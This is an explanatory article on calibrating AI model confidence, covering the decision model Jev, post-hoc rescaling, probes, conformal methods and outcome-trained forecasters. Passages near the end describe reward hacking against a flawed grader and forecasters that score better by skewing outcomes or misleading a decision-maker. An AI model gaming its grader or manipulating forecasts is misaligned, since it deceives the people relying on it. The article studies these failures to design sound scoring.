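In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, a commercial model for small decisions such as routing a support message or flagging a harmful post. A developer sends an input with a question, and Jev returns probabilities instead of text. The probabilities can be for a list of options (a "Choice"), levels on a scale (a "Score") or a yes-or-no statement (a "Noul"). TypeSafe's launch post promised "calibrated probabilities" with every answer.

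Little public evidence supports the promise. TypeSafe calls its training "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" but has not published the method, according to *Narrow Decision Models*, written by employees of Softplan, which is developing its own models of this kind. Rafe and Das (2026) report in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that TypeSafe has published no calibration metrics either.

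Molas (2026) argues in the blog post *Jev can't be calibrated* that Jev's probabilities cannot be calibrated in general. Two companies that send the same message and instructions get the same probability, even if one receives far more spam. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank examples and fitting a correction on a few hundred labelled examples. The argument is correct, but it applies to every classifier that is not told where its inputs come from, and it doesn't show how large Jev's errors are.

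The broadest measurements come from Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, who tested it on 37 public datasets. They gave the same requests to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and read its option probabilities directly. These are some of the results for Choice questions:

| Dataset | Jev's accuracy | Jev's ECE | Qwen's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
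| ARC (school science) | 98.8% | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Belebele (reading, 122 language varieties) | 86.7% | 0.015 | 0.081 |
| Banking77 (customer messages) | 79.7% | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| AfriXNLI (inference, mostly African languages) | 64.0% | 0.165 | 0.142 |
| Emotion (short messages) | 58.5% | 0.279 | 0.249 |

Jev's ECE averaged 0.061 across 22 Choice datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. Pooling all the answers gives an ECE of 0.028, which supports TypeSafe's claim, but three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, and its calibration was generally worst where its accuracy was lowest. Some of the error on the Emotion dataset probably comes from its labels, which were derived from hashtags. Across all 33 datasets with a Choice or yes-or-no question, Jev and Qwen had almost the same average ECE (0.074 and 0.075), so training for calibrated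 decisions gave Jev no clear advantage over a good general model.

Jev's largest systematic error was on rare labels. When Deußer and colleagues asked whether each of many labels applied to a text, Jev gave an average probability of 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. It still ranked the labels well, and choosing new cut-offs from 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.50 to 0.75 on a set of unfair contract terms. Firm B would see the same overestimation of rare labels. It could arise if "yes" was a much more common answer in Jev's training data than in these tests, but TypeSafe has not published what those data contain.

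Rafe and Das found a similar problem in Texas police reports of road crashes. Compared with 2,416 human judgments, Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common most of the events were. Recalibrating on these judgments cut the error by a factor of 3.3. Only one of the two frontier language models tested on the same reports was calibrated without correction. Jev also rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, which is too coarse for events that occur in fewer than one report in a hundred.

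Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, a report by the engineering firm Verne, found an ECE of 0.086 on a sample from Banking77, almost the same as Deußer and colleagues' figure. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time. For 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, so lowering the confidence threshold would not recover it.

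Changing the form of a question can also worsen calibration, even when the data stay the same. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) put the same items to Jev as yes-or-no, scale and choice questions. The yes-or-no probabilities overlapped with the true ones by 0.918 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, and the scale questions did nearly as well. Jev did worse on choice questions, where it tended to give very high probabilities whenever the true probability was at least 0.5. Islam cites an extreme case from a public bug report, in which Jev predicted the face of a fair die with an average probability of 82.9%.

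A low ECE on one task is also weak evidence of how a model will do on another task in the same field. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that Jev was the best calibrated model on medical exam questions, with an ECE of 0.063 compared with 0.146. On difficult diagnostic cases, its AUROC was 0.645, compared with 0.768. On 162 of the exam questions, the right choice was to admit not knowing, and Jev did so on only 10.5% of them.

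### Noticing the change

A developer can look for a shift like the one in the spam example by tracking the share of each predicted label. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open models that, like Jev, choose among fixed options. It compared the predicted labels in each window of 50 inputs with their usual frequencies, and detected 95–99% of the simulated changes in label frequency that methods based on confidence or on the meaning of the inputs had missed. The method needs no labelled answers, but it cannot distinguish a change in the messages from a change in the model's mistakes.

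They also tested whether a model could keep its error rate below 10% by abstaining. The tests covered new subjects, changed label frequencies, requests that fitted none of the options, and altered lists of options. Three rules decided when the model should answer:

| Rule for answering | Tests with more than 10% errors, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Learned risk score, certified threshold | 3–5 |
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 5–15 |
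| Conformal set with exactly one option | 9–14 |

The ranges cover different models. The certified thresholds came from the Learn Then Test procedure, which allows a 10% chance of failure even without any shift, so two or three failures in 27 would not be surprising. By that standard the learned score did well, partly because its training and certification data already included two shifted datasets. The conformal sets' guarantee does not cover the error rate among the questions answered, so their result does not contradict it. Saeed and colleagues state that no method can guarantee the error rate under a shift it has never seen, so for these tests they could only count the failures.

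## Is a simple correction after training enough?

Miscalibrated language models are usually overconfident, often by a similar amount on all questions of a given kind. A sceptic of retraining would therefore leave the model unchanged, mark a few hundred of its answers right or wrong, and use them to fit a formula that corrects its stated confidence. The formula doesn't change the answers, so it cannot make them less accurate. It also works with closed commercial models and takes almost no computation to fit. If this correction is enough, developers have little reason to retrain a model with a new reward or average over many adapters.

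### Three ways to rescale a confidence

Temperature scaling converts a confidence c to log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), divides them by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. The developer usually picks the T that gives the best log score on the marked answers. If a model's answers at confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 are right 82%, 73% and 61% of the time, a T of 3 corrects all three levels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this fitted temperature from the one users set by hand to control how varied generated text is.

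Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a constant a and adds a constant b. Isotonic regression, which Venn–Abers predictors use, takes the observed accuracy at each confidence level instead of fitting a formula, and pools neighbouring levels whose accuracies are in the wrong order.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels. The best constants are T = 8.8 for temperature scaling, and a = 0.437 and b = −0.993 for Platt scaling.

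| Stated confidence | Accuracy | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Average gap: 0.35 | | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.005 |

Dividing positive log-odds by T leaves them positive, so temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. Three of the four levels need that change, and Platt scaling can make it because it adds a constant b. Isotonic regression comes closest, but the table uses the same answers for fitting and testing, and isotonic regression can fit chance differences most closely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it therefore needs more labelled data.

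The evidence for these corrections is strong. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, fitting each correction on 200 marked answers. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every case, however accurate the model was. Across the 22 combinations of model and test, average ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.12 with temperature scaling and to 0.06 with Platt scaling. Platt scaling raised ECE in only one combination, where it was already 0.023.

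More elaborate methods do not always outperform a simple correction. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares output corrections with changes to the internal components that inflate a model's stated confidence. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, while the better internal change reached 0.018. Platt scaling also had lower error in the other three comparisons, though the two kinds of method were scored on slightly different sets of answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which proposes a rival method, describes temperature scaling as often more effective than label smoothing and related changes to training. Simple corrections also work on token probabilities. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) finds that they can be effective on mathematics questions even when the initial ECE is high.

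### Why rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged

Suppose a right answer has confidence c, a wrong answer has confidence d, and g is a strictly increasing correction. Then g(c) is greater than g(d) exactly when c is greater than d, and g(c) equals g(d) exactly when c equals d. The AUROC depends only on these comparisons, so the correction does not change it. Temperature scaling is strictly increasing for every positive T, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing for every positive a.

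Shen proves the same for abstention. Any threshold on the corrected confidence keeps the same answers as some threshold on the original confidence, so the correction cannot reduce the errors among a given number of kept answers. It only lets the developer predict the error rate at each threshold.

This matters because the average AUROC in Shen's tests was only 0.54. After Platt scaling, Gemma3-12B had an ECE of 0.05 on ARC and an AUROC of 0.51. A user would know that about nine in ten of its answers were right, but its confidence scores would barely help identify the wrong ones. Shen also calculated which models could answer alone under the requirement that, with 95% certainty, no more than 20% of the answers they gave would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations met this requirement, and none did when the limit was 10%.

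Pooling creates ties, so isotonic regression can change the AUROC slightly. In the example above, it raises the AUROC by 0.0025 because the levels of 0.80 and 0.90 were in the wrong order. On new answers, the ties can also remove useful distinctions. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 confidence levels to about five, and sometimes to one.

Questions with several options are also an exception, because the proof covers corrections of a single number, while temperature scaling acts on all the option probabilities at once. Suppose one question has two options at 0.69 and 0.31, and another has one option at 0.82 and three at 0.06 each. With T at 2, the top probabilities become 0.60 and 0.55, so the first question now ranks above the second.

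### Correcting groups separately

The right correction varies between models and kinds of question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature in Shen's tests was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. On the 14 combinations that temperature scaling could handle, a single shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157 and one temperature per test gave 0.155. Fitting a separate temperature for each model on each test gave 0.072. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes a similar problem with the reward models that score answers during training, where the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt.

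Separate corrections for each subject can improve the ranking of answers as well as the calibration. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence in each of 100 programming answers, of which 80 are right, and each of 100 medical answers, of which 60 are right. A single correction would change every confidence to 0.7 and leave the AUROC at 0.5. Separate corrections would change the confidences to 0.8 for programming and 0.6 for medicine, and raise the AUROC to 0.62.

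Groups often overlap, since a question can be both medical and in Spanish, so correcting confidence for one group can disturb another. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore repeats the correction. The procedure looks for a group in which average confidence and accuracy differ by more than a tolerance, and usually checks each confidence level within the group too. It shifts those confidences by the gap, then looks again.

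Each shift lowers the Brier score by the group's share of all answers times the square of the gap, so the process must end. If every shifted group contains at least a tenth of the answers and every gap is at least 0.05, each shift lowers the score by at least 0.00025, so there can be at most 4,000 shifts. In practice, the limit is the number of marked answers. With 100 marked answers in a group, the standard error of its accuracy can be as high as five percentage points, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

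### Classifiers, probes and repeated samples

A separate classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones can learn that some topics are hard or that a particular step looks doubtful. It can therefore rank two answers differently even if the original model gave both a confidence of 0.9. Classifiers of this kind came close to RLCR on familiar questions. They need text but no access to the model's internals, and their main drawback is that they require running a second model.

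A linear probe usually takes much less computation because it needs only a weighted sum of the model's activations. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained one on Qwen3-14B's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activations between the reasoning and the answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe's ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, another factual dataset, the ECEs were 0.014 and 0.529, and the probe's AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for stated confidence.

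The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.65, and choosing the answer with the highest probe score worked about as well as majority voting. On mathematics problems, its ranking remained useful, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

Simple probes seem to be enough. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a second layer to the probe made no difference. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes on activations pooled across the whole reasoning text of a forecasting model trained by reinforcement learning. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, so the activations still contained useful information after training that the stated probabilities did not reflect.

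Repeated samples also add information. Semantic entropy measures how evenly the sampled answers spread over different meanings, counting two answers as the same if each implies the other. If seven of ten samples mean one thing, two mean another and one means a third, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Treating all ten wordings as different answers would give 3.32 bits.

Semantic entropy is not a probability of being right, so a developer who needs that probability must still fit a correction on answers marked as right or wrong. Vote shares need the same kind of correction. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses Platt scaling and isotonic regression to correct them when several models vote on an answer. Sampling typically multiplies the compute for each question by about ten. A probe that predicts semantic entropy from one answer's activations can avoid most of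 that extra compute.

### A small calibrator against trained forecasters

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to read a question and another model's forecast, then correct the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that this separate calibrator outperformed models fine-tuned for forecasting.

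The dataset contains 11,355 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, split by date into 7,824 for training, 1,917 for validation and 1,614 for testing. The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. Its average is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. One version learned only from outcomes, using the log score. The other also learned to match the distribution of human forecasts or market prices.

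The comparison models were OpenForecaster-8B and Future-as-a-label-32B. Other researchers had trained them from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using reinforcement learning with rewards that include a proper scoring rule.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, Brier score | AUROC | ECE | Qwen3-32B, Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.185 | 0.633 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
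| Average of ten forecasts | 0.169 | 0.661 | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.700 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.633 | 0.094 | 0.142 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.638 | 0.054 | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.040 |
| Trained forecaster | 0.157 | 0.663 | 0.084 | 0.137 | 0.677 | 0.046 |
| Calibrator, outcomes only | 0.138 | 0.662 | 0.044 | 0.135 | 0.684 | 0.044 |
| Calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.137 | 0.673 | 0.050 | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.046 |

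Even isotonic regression matched or beat the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which supports correction after training, but much of the improvement could come from learning how rarely events on these platforms happen. In the test set, 83% of events did not happen, so a constant forecast of 17% would have a Brier score of 0.141, better than OpenForecaster-8B's and close to the calibrator's. The calibrator and the simpler corrections also learned from the same platforms as the test questions, while neither forecaster's described training data includes Polymarket, which supplied 1,194 of the 1,614 test questions.

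The calibrator is also a small forecaster. When Dai and colleagues gave it only the question, its AUROC was 0.650, higher than that of Qwen3-8B's stated forecasts. On the larger model, the calibrator trained on both outcomes and human forecasts beat the trained forecaster by only 0.004 in Brier score and 0.009 in AUROC. The calibrator trained only on outcomes beat it by less than the variation between its own training runs. Averaging ten forecasts gave the highest AUROC on that model, but the average was less well calibrated. A strictly increasing correction could lower its ECE without changing its AUROC, but the study did not test this.

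The simple corrections failed on a set of 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. The calibrator lowered the ECE to 0.059, perhaps because it could consider each question's subject.

Applying the calibrator to the two trained forecasters also worked well, giving AUROCs of 0.690 and 0.694, both higher than either forecaster had alone. Xu and colleagues call for comparisons that use the same data, model and computation, because otherwise reward training may get credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could remove.

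### A closer match

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models to label text safe or unsafe, using the same 500 examples from OpenAI Moderation, and also tested them on XSTest, which was not used in training. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its final label.

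The calibration-aware method trains the reasoning with a reward for correctness only. It also trains the final label's probability towards 1 after a right answer and towards an even split between the labels after a wrong one. The table gives ECEs, and its "log score" row shows models trained directly on the right labels, without reasoning.

| Method | Moderation, 1.7B | 4B | 8B | XSTest, 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
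|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.119 | 0.083 | 0.068 |
| Correctness-only | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.107 | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.135 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.128 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| Calibration-aware | 0.087 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| with isotonic regression | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.035 |

Ordinary training followed by isotonic regression beat calibration-aware training alone in five of the six columns. With Platt scaling instead (not shown), it did so in three. Yaldiz and colleagues nevertheless describe their training method's improvements as larger and more consistent. Combining calibration-aware training with isotonic regression did give a lower ECE than ordinary training plus isotonic regression in every column but the last.

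The comparison still doesn't settle the case against scoring rules, because the calibration-aware loss is not proper. If there are two labels and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the probability that minimizes the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The loss therefore encourages some overconfidence, which a later correction can remove. The models trained with the log score, which is proper, were well calibrated on moderation without any correction, but across the study's datasets they were on average about three points less accurate than the models that reasoned. The corrections also used extra labelled examples, so even this comparison did not use fully equal data.

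### Combining the methods

A developer can use almost any of these signals as the score in conformal prediction, including a trained confidence, a probe's output or the disagreement among an ensemble's members. The guarantee is the same whichever score is used, but a better score makes the results more useful.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and may give wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions. If its confidence is uninformative, it can answer only about 25 questions, with 20 right and 5 wrong. If a better score places 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones below the threshold, it can answer 65, with 60 right and 5 wrong. Platt scaling would not help, because it keeps the answers in the same order, and a conformal threshold on a single confidence depends only on that order.

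One method's confidence estimates can also serve as training labels for another. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used its probe to score Qwen3-14B's own sampled answers, replaced the confidence written in each answer with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers. The average ECE of stated confidence on unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The fine-tuned model doesn't need the probe, so even a service that returns only text can provide the improved confidence estimates.

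*Narrow Decision Models* describes a full design for routing legal documents, which trains the model on the log and Brier scores together, fits a temperature for each type of question and sends uncertain cases to a person. It suggests adding conformal methods once real labelled documents are available, because its synthetic calibration data would not be exchangeable with them. It also sets a lower limit on the temperature, because if every answer in the calibration set happens to be right, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero, which would push the model's confidence in every answer towards 100%.

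The approaches differ most in the access and labels they need. The label counts below are rough guides based on the experiments, not minimums.

| Approach | Access to the model | Labelled answers | Extra samples or passes in use | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature or Platt scaling | Confidence only | Hundreds | None | No |
| Isotonic regression | Confidence only | About a thousand or more | None | No |
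| Group calibration | Confidence only | Hundreds per group | None | No |
| Separate classifier | Text | Thousands | None | Yes |
| Probe | Activations | Thousands | None | No |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Text | None to rank answers, hundreds for probabilities | About ten | Often, to compare meanings |
| Training on a scoring rule | Weights | Thousands | None | No |
| Conformal prediction | Any score | Hundreds, more for separate groups | Often, for open-ended answers | Sometimes, as a verifier |
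| Bayesian adapters | Weights | The fine-tuning set, from a few hundred | Several full passes | No |

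## What happens when the correct answer is unknown or depends on the forecast?

Scoring-rule rewards, conformal thresholds and Bayesian fine-tuning all depend on answers that somebody has checked. But calibrated confidence would be most useful on questions that people cannot check, such as whether an untested drug is safe or what caused a financial crisis.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose a grader marks a share e of answers wrongly, at random. If an answer has probability p of being right, the grader marks it right with probability

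r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

A proper scoring rule then gives the best expected score for reporting r rather than p. With e = 0.1, r = 0.1 + 0.8p, so training pulls the forecast down to 0.86 when p is 0.95 and up to 0.14 when p is 0.05.

A developer who knows e can easily undo random errors of this kind. These errors don't change the order of the answers, so (r − 0.1)/0.8 recovers p. The developer can also apply the scoring rule to 0.1 + 0.8q instead of the stated confidence q, which makes the true probability the best report again. A Bayesian likelihood can include the error rate in the same way.

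Real graders tend to make errors that depend on the answer. If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones, an answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct has a 0.59 probability of being accepted. These errors can also change which answer the model gives. Under RLCR, the expected reward for an honest report is the square of the probability that the grader accepts the answer. A plausible falsehood that the grader accepts 80% of the time therefore has a higher expected reward (0.64) than an unfamiliar truth that it accepts 70% of the time (0.49).

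The effect on a conformal threshold depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose 10% of the labels in a multiple-choice calibration set name a wrong option at random. A threshold that covers 90% of the labels satisfies

0.9C + 0.1W = 0.9,

where C is the coverage of right answers and W is the share of wrong labels that the sets include. If W is 0.3, C is 0.97. The sets are larger than they need to be, but the guarantee survives. With a 95% target, the sets must include at least half the wrong labels, even if they never miss a right answer.

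Suppose a rule limits wrong answers to 5% of all questions. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers, a model that answers half the questions, all correctly, already reaches the limit. If the grader instead accepts half of the model's confident mistakes, the true rate of wrong answers can reach 10%, which breaks the guarantee.

Model graders can be accurate when they have a reference answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to check whether short answers matched the reference. The two models agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found their grading at least 95% accurate. If 5% of grades were wrong at random, a true accuracy of 0.95 would fall only to about 0.91 when measured.

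Optimising against a grader is more dangerous, because it favours outputs that the grader mistakenly scores too high. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) studied this with small programs, whose real quality they could measure by running them. They generated many programs for each task and kept the one that a simple learned grader scored highest. The real quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while choosing by running the programs reached 0.83.

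The same pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. With a fixed reward model, the reward kept rising while the real quality of the programs fell by 90%. When the reward model was refitted during training, using real results for about a tenth of the programs, real quality was six times as high as with the fixed one. In separate tests with language models as judges, a weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one stayed more reliable. A modest number of real outcomes may therefore be more useful than a large number of model judgments.

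### Labels from events

Elections, court rulings and company results eventually provide labels that no grader could have supplied in advance. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used such outcomes to turn news archives into training data. Yes-or-no questions were generated from articles published before a past cutoff date, and the model gave a probability after seeing only those articles. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to determine what had happened, and the log score of the forecast became the reward. The labels still come from a model, but it has evidence that the forecaster lacked, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

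This training does not work if the model can find out the outcome. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the inputs from leakage through pretraining. Input leakage can be hard to notice, because news sites update old articles and search engines rank pages using later information. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news and withheld everything from the last month before each event. They also had a model rewrite questions whose wording gave away the answer. Without this rewriting, training made the forecasts worse, possibly because the model learned to look for hints.

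Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, added three safeguards to their test set:

- Every test forecast was dated after the last training question had resolved.
- Every test question had been due to close by the time they built the set. Otherwise, a question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" could appear among the resolved questions only if the answer was yes.
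- OpenAI's o3 flagged questions whose news stories contained later information, and they removed those questions.

They also showed the model each training question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

Leakage through pretraining is harder to exclude. Because Qwen3's developers have not published its training data cutoff, Chandak and colleagues tested only on events after its release in April 2025. *Future-as-Label* also trained a Qwen3 model, but its test period began in February 2025, so some of the events could have been in the model's pretraining data. The larger Qwen3 model in the comparison may have had the same advantage.

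*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find its own evidence as well. The model searched an archive, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates, using only information available on each date. Every forecast received a Brier score against the eventual outcome. The table compares the three projects. AlphaBet's scores add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with the other projects' scores.

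| Trained model | Test questions | Brier score before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (2025) | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI o1: 0.202; market price: 0.151 |
| Qwen3-32B (*Future-as-Label*) | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B: 0.211 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (AlphaBet) | 230 events, 797 forecasts | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.624 |

Training on outcomes let each model match or beat a much larger or stronger one, and it also improved calibration. The ECE on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Averaging seven forecasts, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1, but it still fell well short of the market. AlphaBet's average log score was also 0.40 below the crowd forecast's.

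Ye and colleagues tested whether AlphaBet had learned to find better evidence or to draw better conclusions from it. They gave different models the articles that AlphaBet and the untrained model had found. AlphaBet's articles lowered every model's Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both models read the same articles, AlphaBet's forecasts beat the untrained model's by about 0.06. More than half of that advantage remained when neither model had any articles, so much of the gain came from better general judgment about how likely such events are.

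In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports that training on about 10,000 questions raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best frontier models. On this scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. News supplied with the later training questions could therefore have revealed some of the test outcomes. Turtel and colleagues' first safeguard would have prevented this.

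The best AI forecasters are now close to the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from elite human forecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. Many of the leading systems combine several models with elaborate research tools, so these results do not show how much scoring-rule training contributed. The most relevant evidence on that question is *AI reaches human superforecaster range* from Lightning Rod Labs, which employs Turtel. The company says its Foresight-v3 model came fourth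 on ForecastBench, with 67.7 points against 69.3 for the human median.

Real-world events can provide training labels only for questions that eventually resolve, preferably soon. Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training also improved calibration on unrelated benchmarks, which gives some hope of wider benefits, although those benchmarks also had known answers.

### Forecasts that change their outcomes

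Published forecasts can influence events. A newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one, and a warning about an epidemic may lead to measures that prevent it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a proper scoring rule does not necessarily reward accuracy in such cases.

Suppose that reporting a probability q makes the event's true probability 0.2 + 0.6q. A report is accurate if it equals the probability that it brings about, so q = 0.2 + 0.6q, which is true only at 0.5. These are the expected Brier scores:

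| Report | Resulting probability | Error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The only accurate report gets the worst score. If P is the event's probability after the report, the expected score is the squared difference between the report and P, plus P(1 − P). Normally the forecaster cannot affect the second term, but here an extreme report makes the event more predictable, which lowers that term by more than it raises the squared error. The log score also fails, because its best reports are about 0.16 and 0.84, and reporting 0.84 produces a true probability of only 0.70.

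Weaker influence also distorts forecasts. If reporting q makes the probability 0.3 + 0.2(q − 0.3), the accurate report is 0.3, but the best expected Brier score comes from reporting about 0.23, which makes the probability about 0.29. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, some influence of this kind makes an inaccurate report optimal, and that under mild assumptions the best report is almost never exactly accurate. For two outcomes, the gap between the best report under the Brier score and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence (0.2 here) times the distance between the report and 0.5.

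They also prove that, with two outcomes, certain scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but these rules penalize misreports very unevenly. An exponential rule could move the best report in the main example to 0.525, where the true probability is 0.515. But it would penalize a small misreport about 22,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half, so a model would learn little about the middle of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

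Accuracy alone would not determine which forecast to give, because several forecasts may be accurate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability that results from making them. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the scoring rule gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the one after which the bank would probably survive.

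One remedy is to train the model as if its forecasts had no influence. The developer collects outcomes under the current forecast, treats them as fixed, retrains the model and repeats. In the main example, a first forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and eventually 0.5. Training on past events is similarly safe because the outcomes were settled before the model made its forecasts. A live training environment, such as the one described in *FutureWorld* (2026), avoids leakage from the future, but it could reward the model for influencing outcomes if its forecasts reached people who could act on them.

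Another remedy is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes an epidemic in which officials impose distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above 50% leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a lower one leaves it to happen. A forecast of a large outbreak without distancing and none with it is right whatever the officials do.

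Conditional forecasts create a new problem for scoring because only the chosen option gets tried. Suppose treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B 5%, and a doctor chooses whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the doctor to choose A, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the forecaster instead claims that A works 1% of the time, the doctor chooses B, so the false forecast for A is never tested and the expected score improves to about 0.05.

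Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail when the forecast affects the outcome, and offer two solutions. One ties the score to the decision-maker's goals, so that the forecaster gains from a good choice. The other scores only the gap between the forecast q and the true probability P, which removes the reward for predictability. With two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast, (q − y₁)(q − y₂) averages to the square of this gap, (q − P)². Such repetition is possible for a treatment given to many patients but not for a single election. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, relies on audits instead and constructs a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation in that setting.

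### Questions nobody can grade

Some questions never resolve, and no grader can be trusted to score the answers. A pretrained model answers such questions by imitating what people write, including their shared mistakes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would look for theories that explain the available data and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it.

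The calculation is the posterior average from the section on Bayesian methods, taken over explanations of the world instead of adapters:

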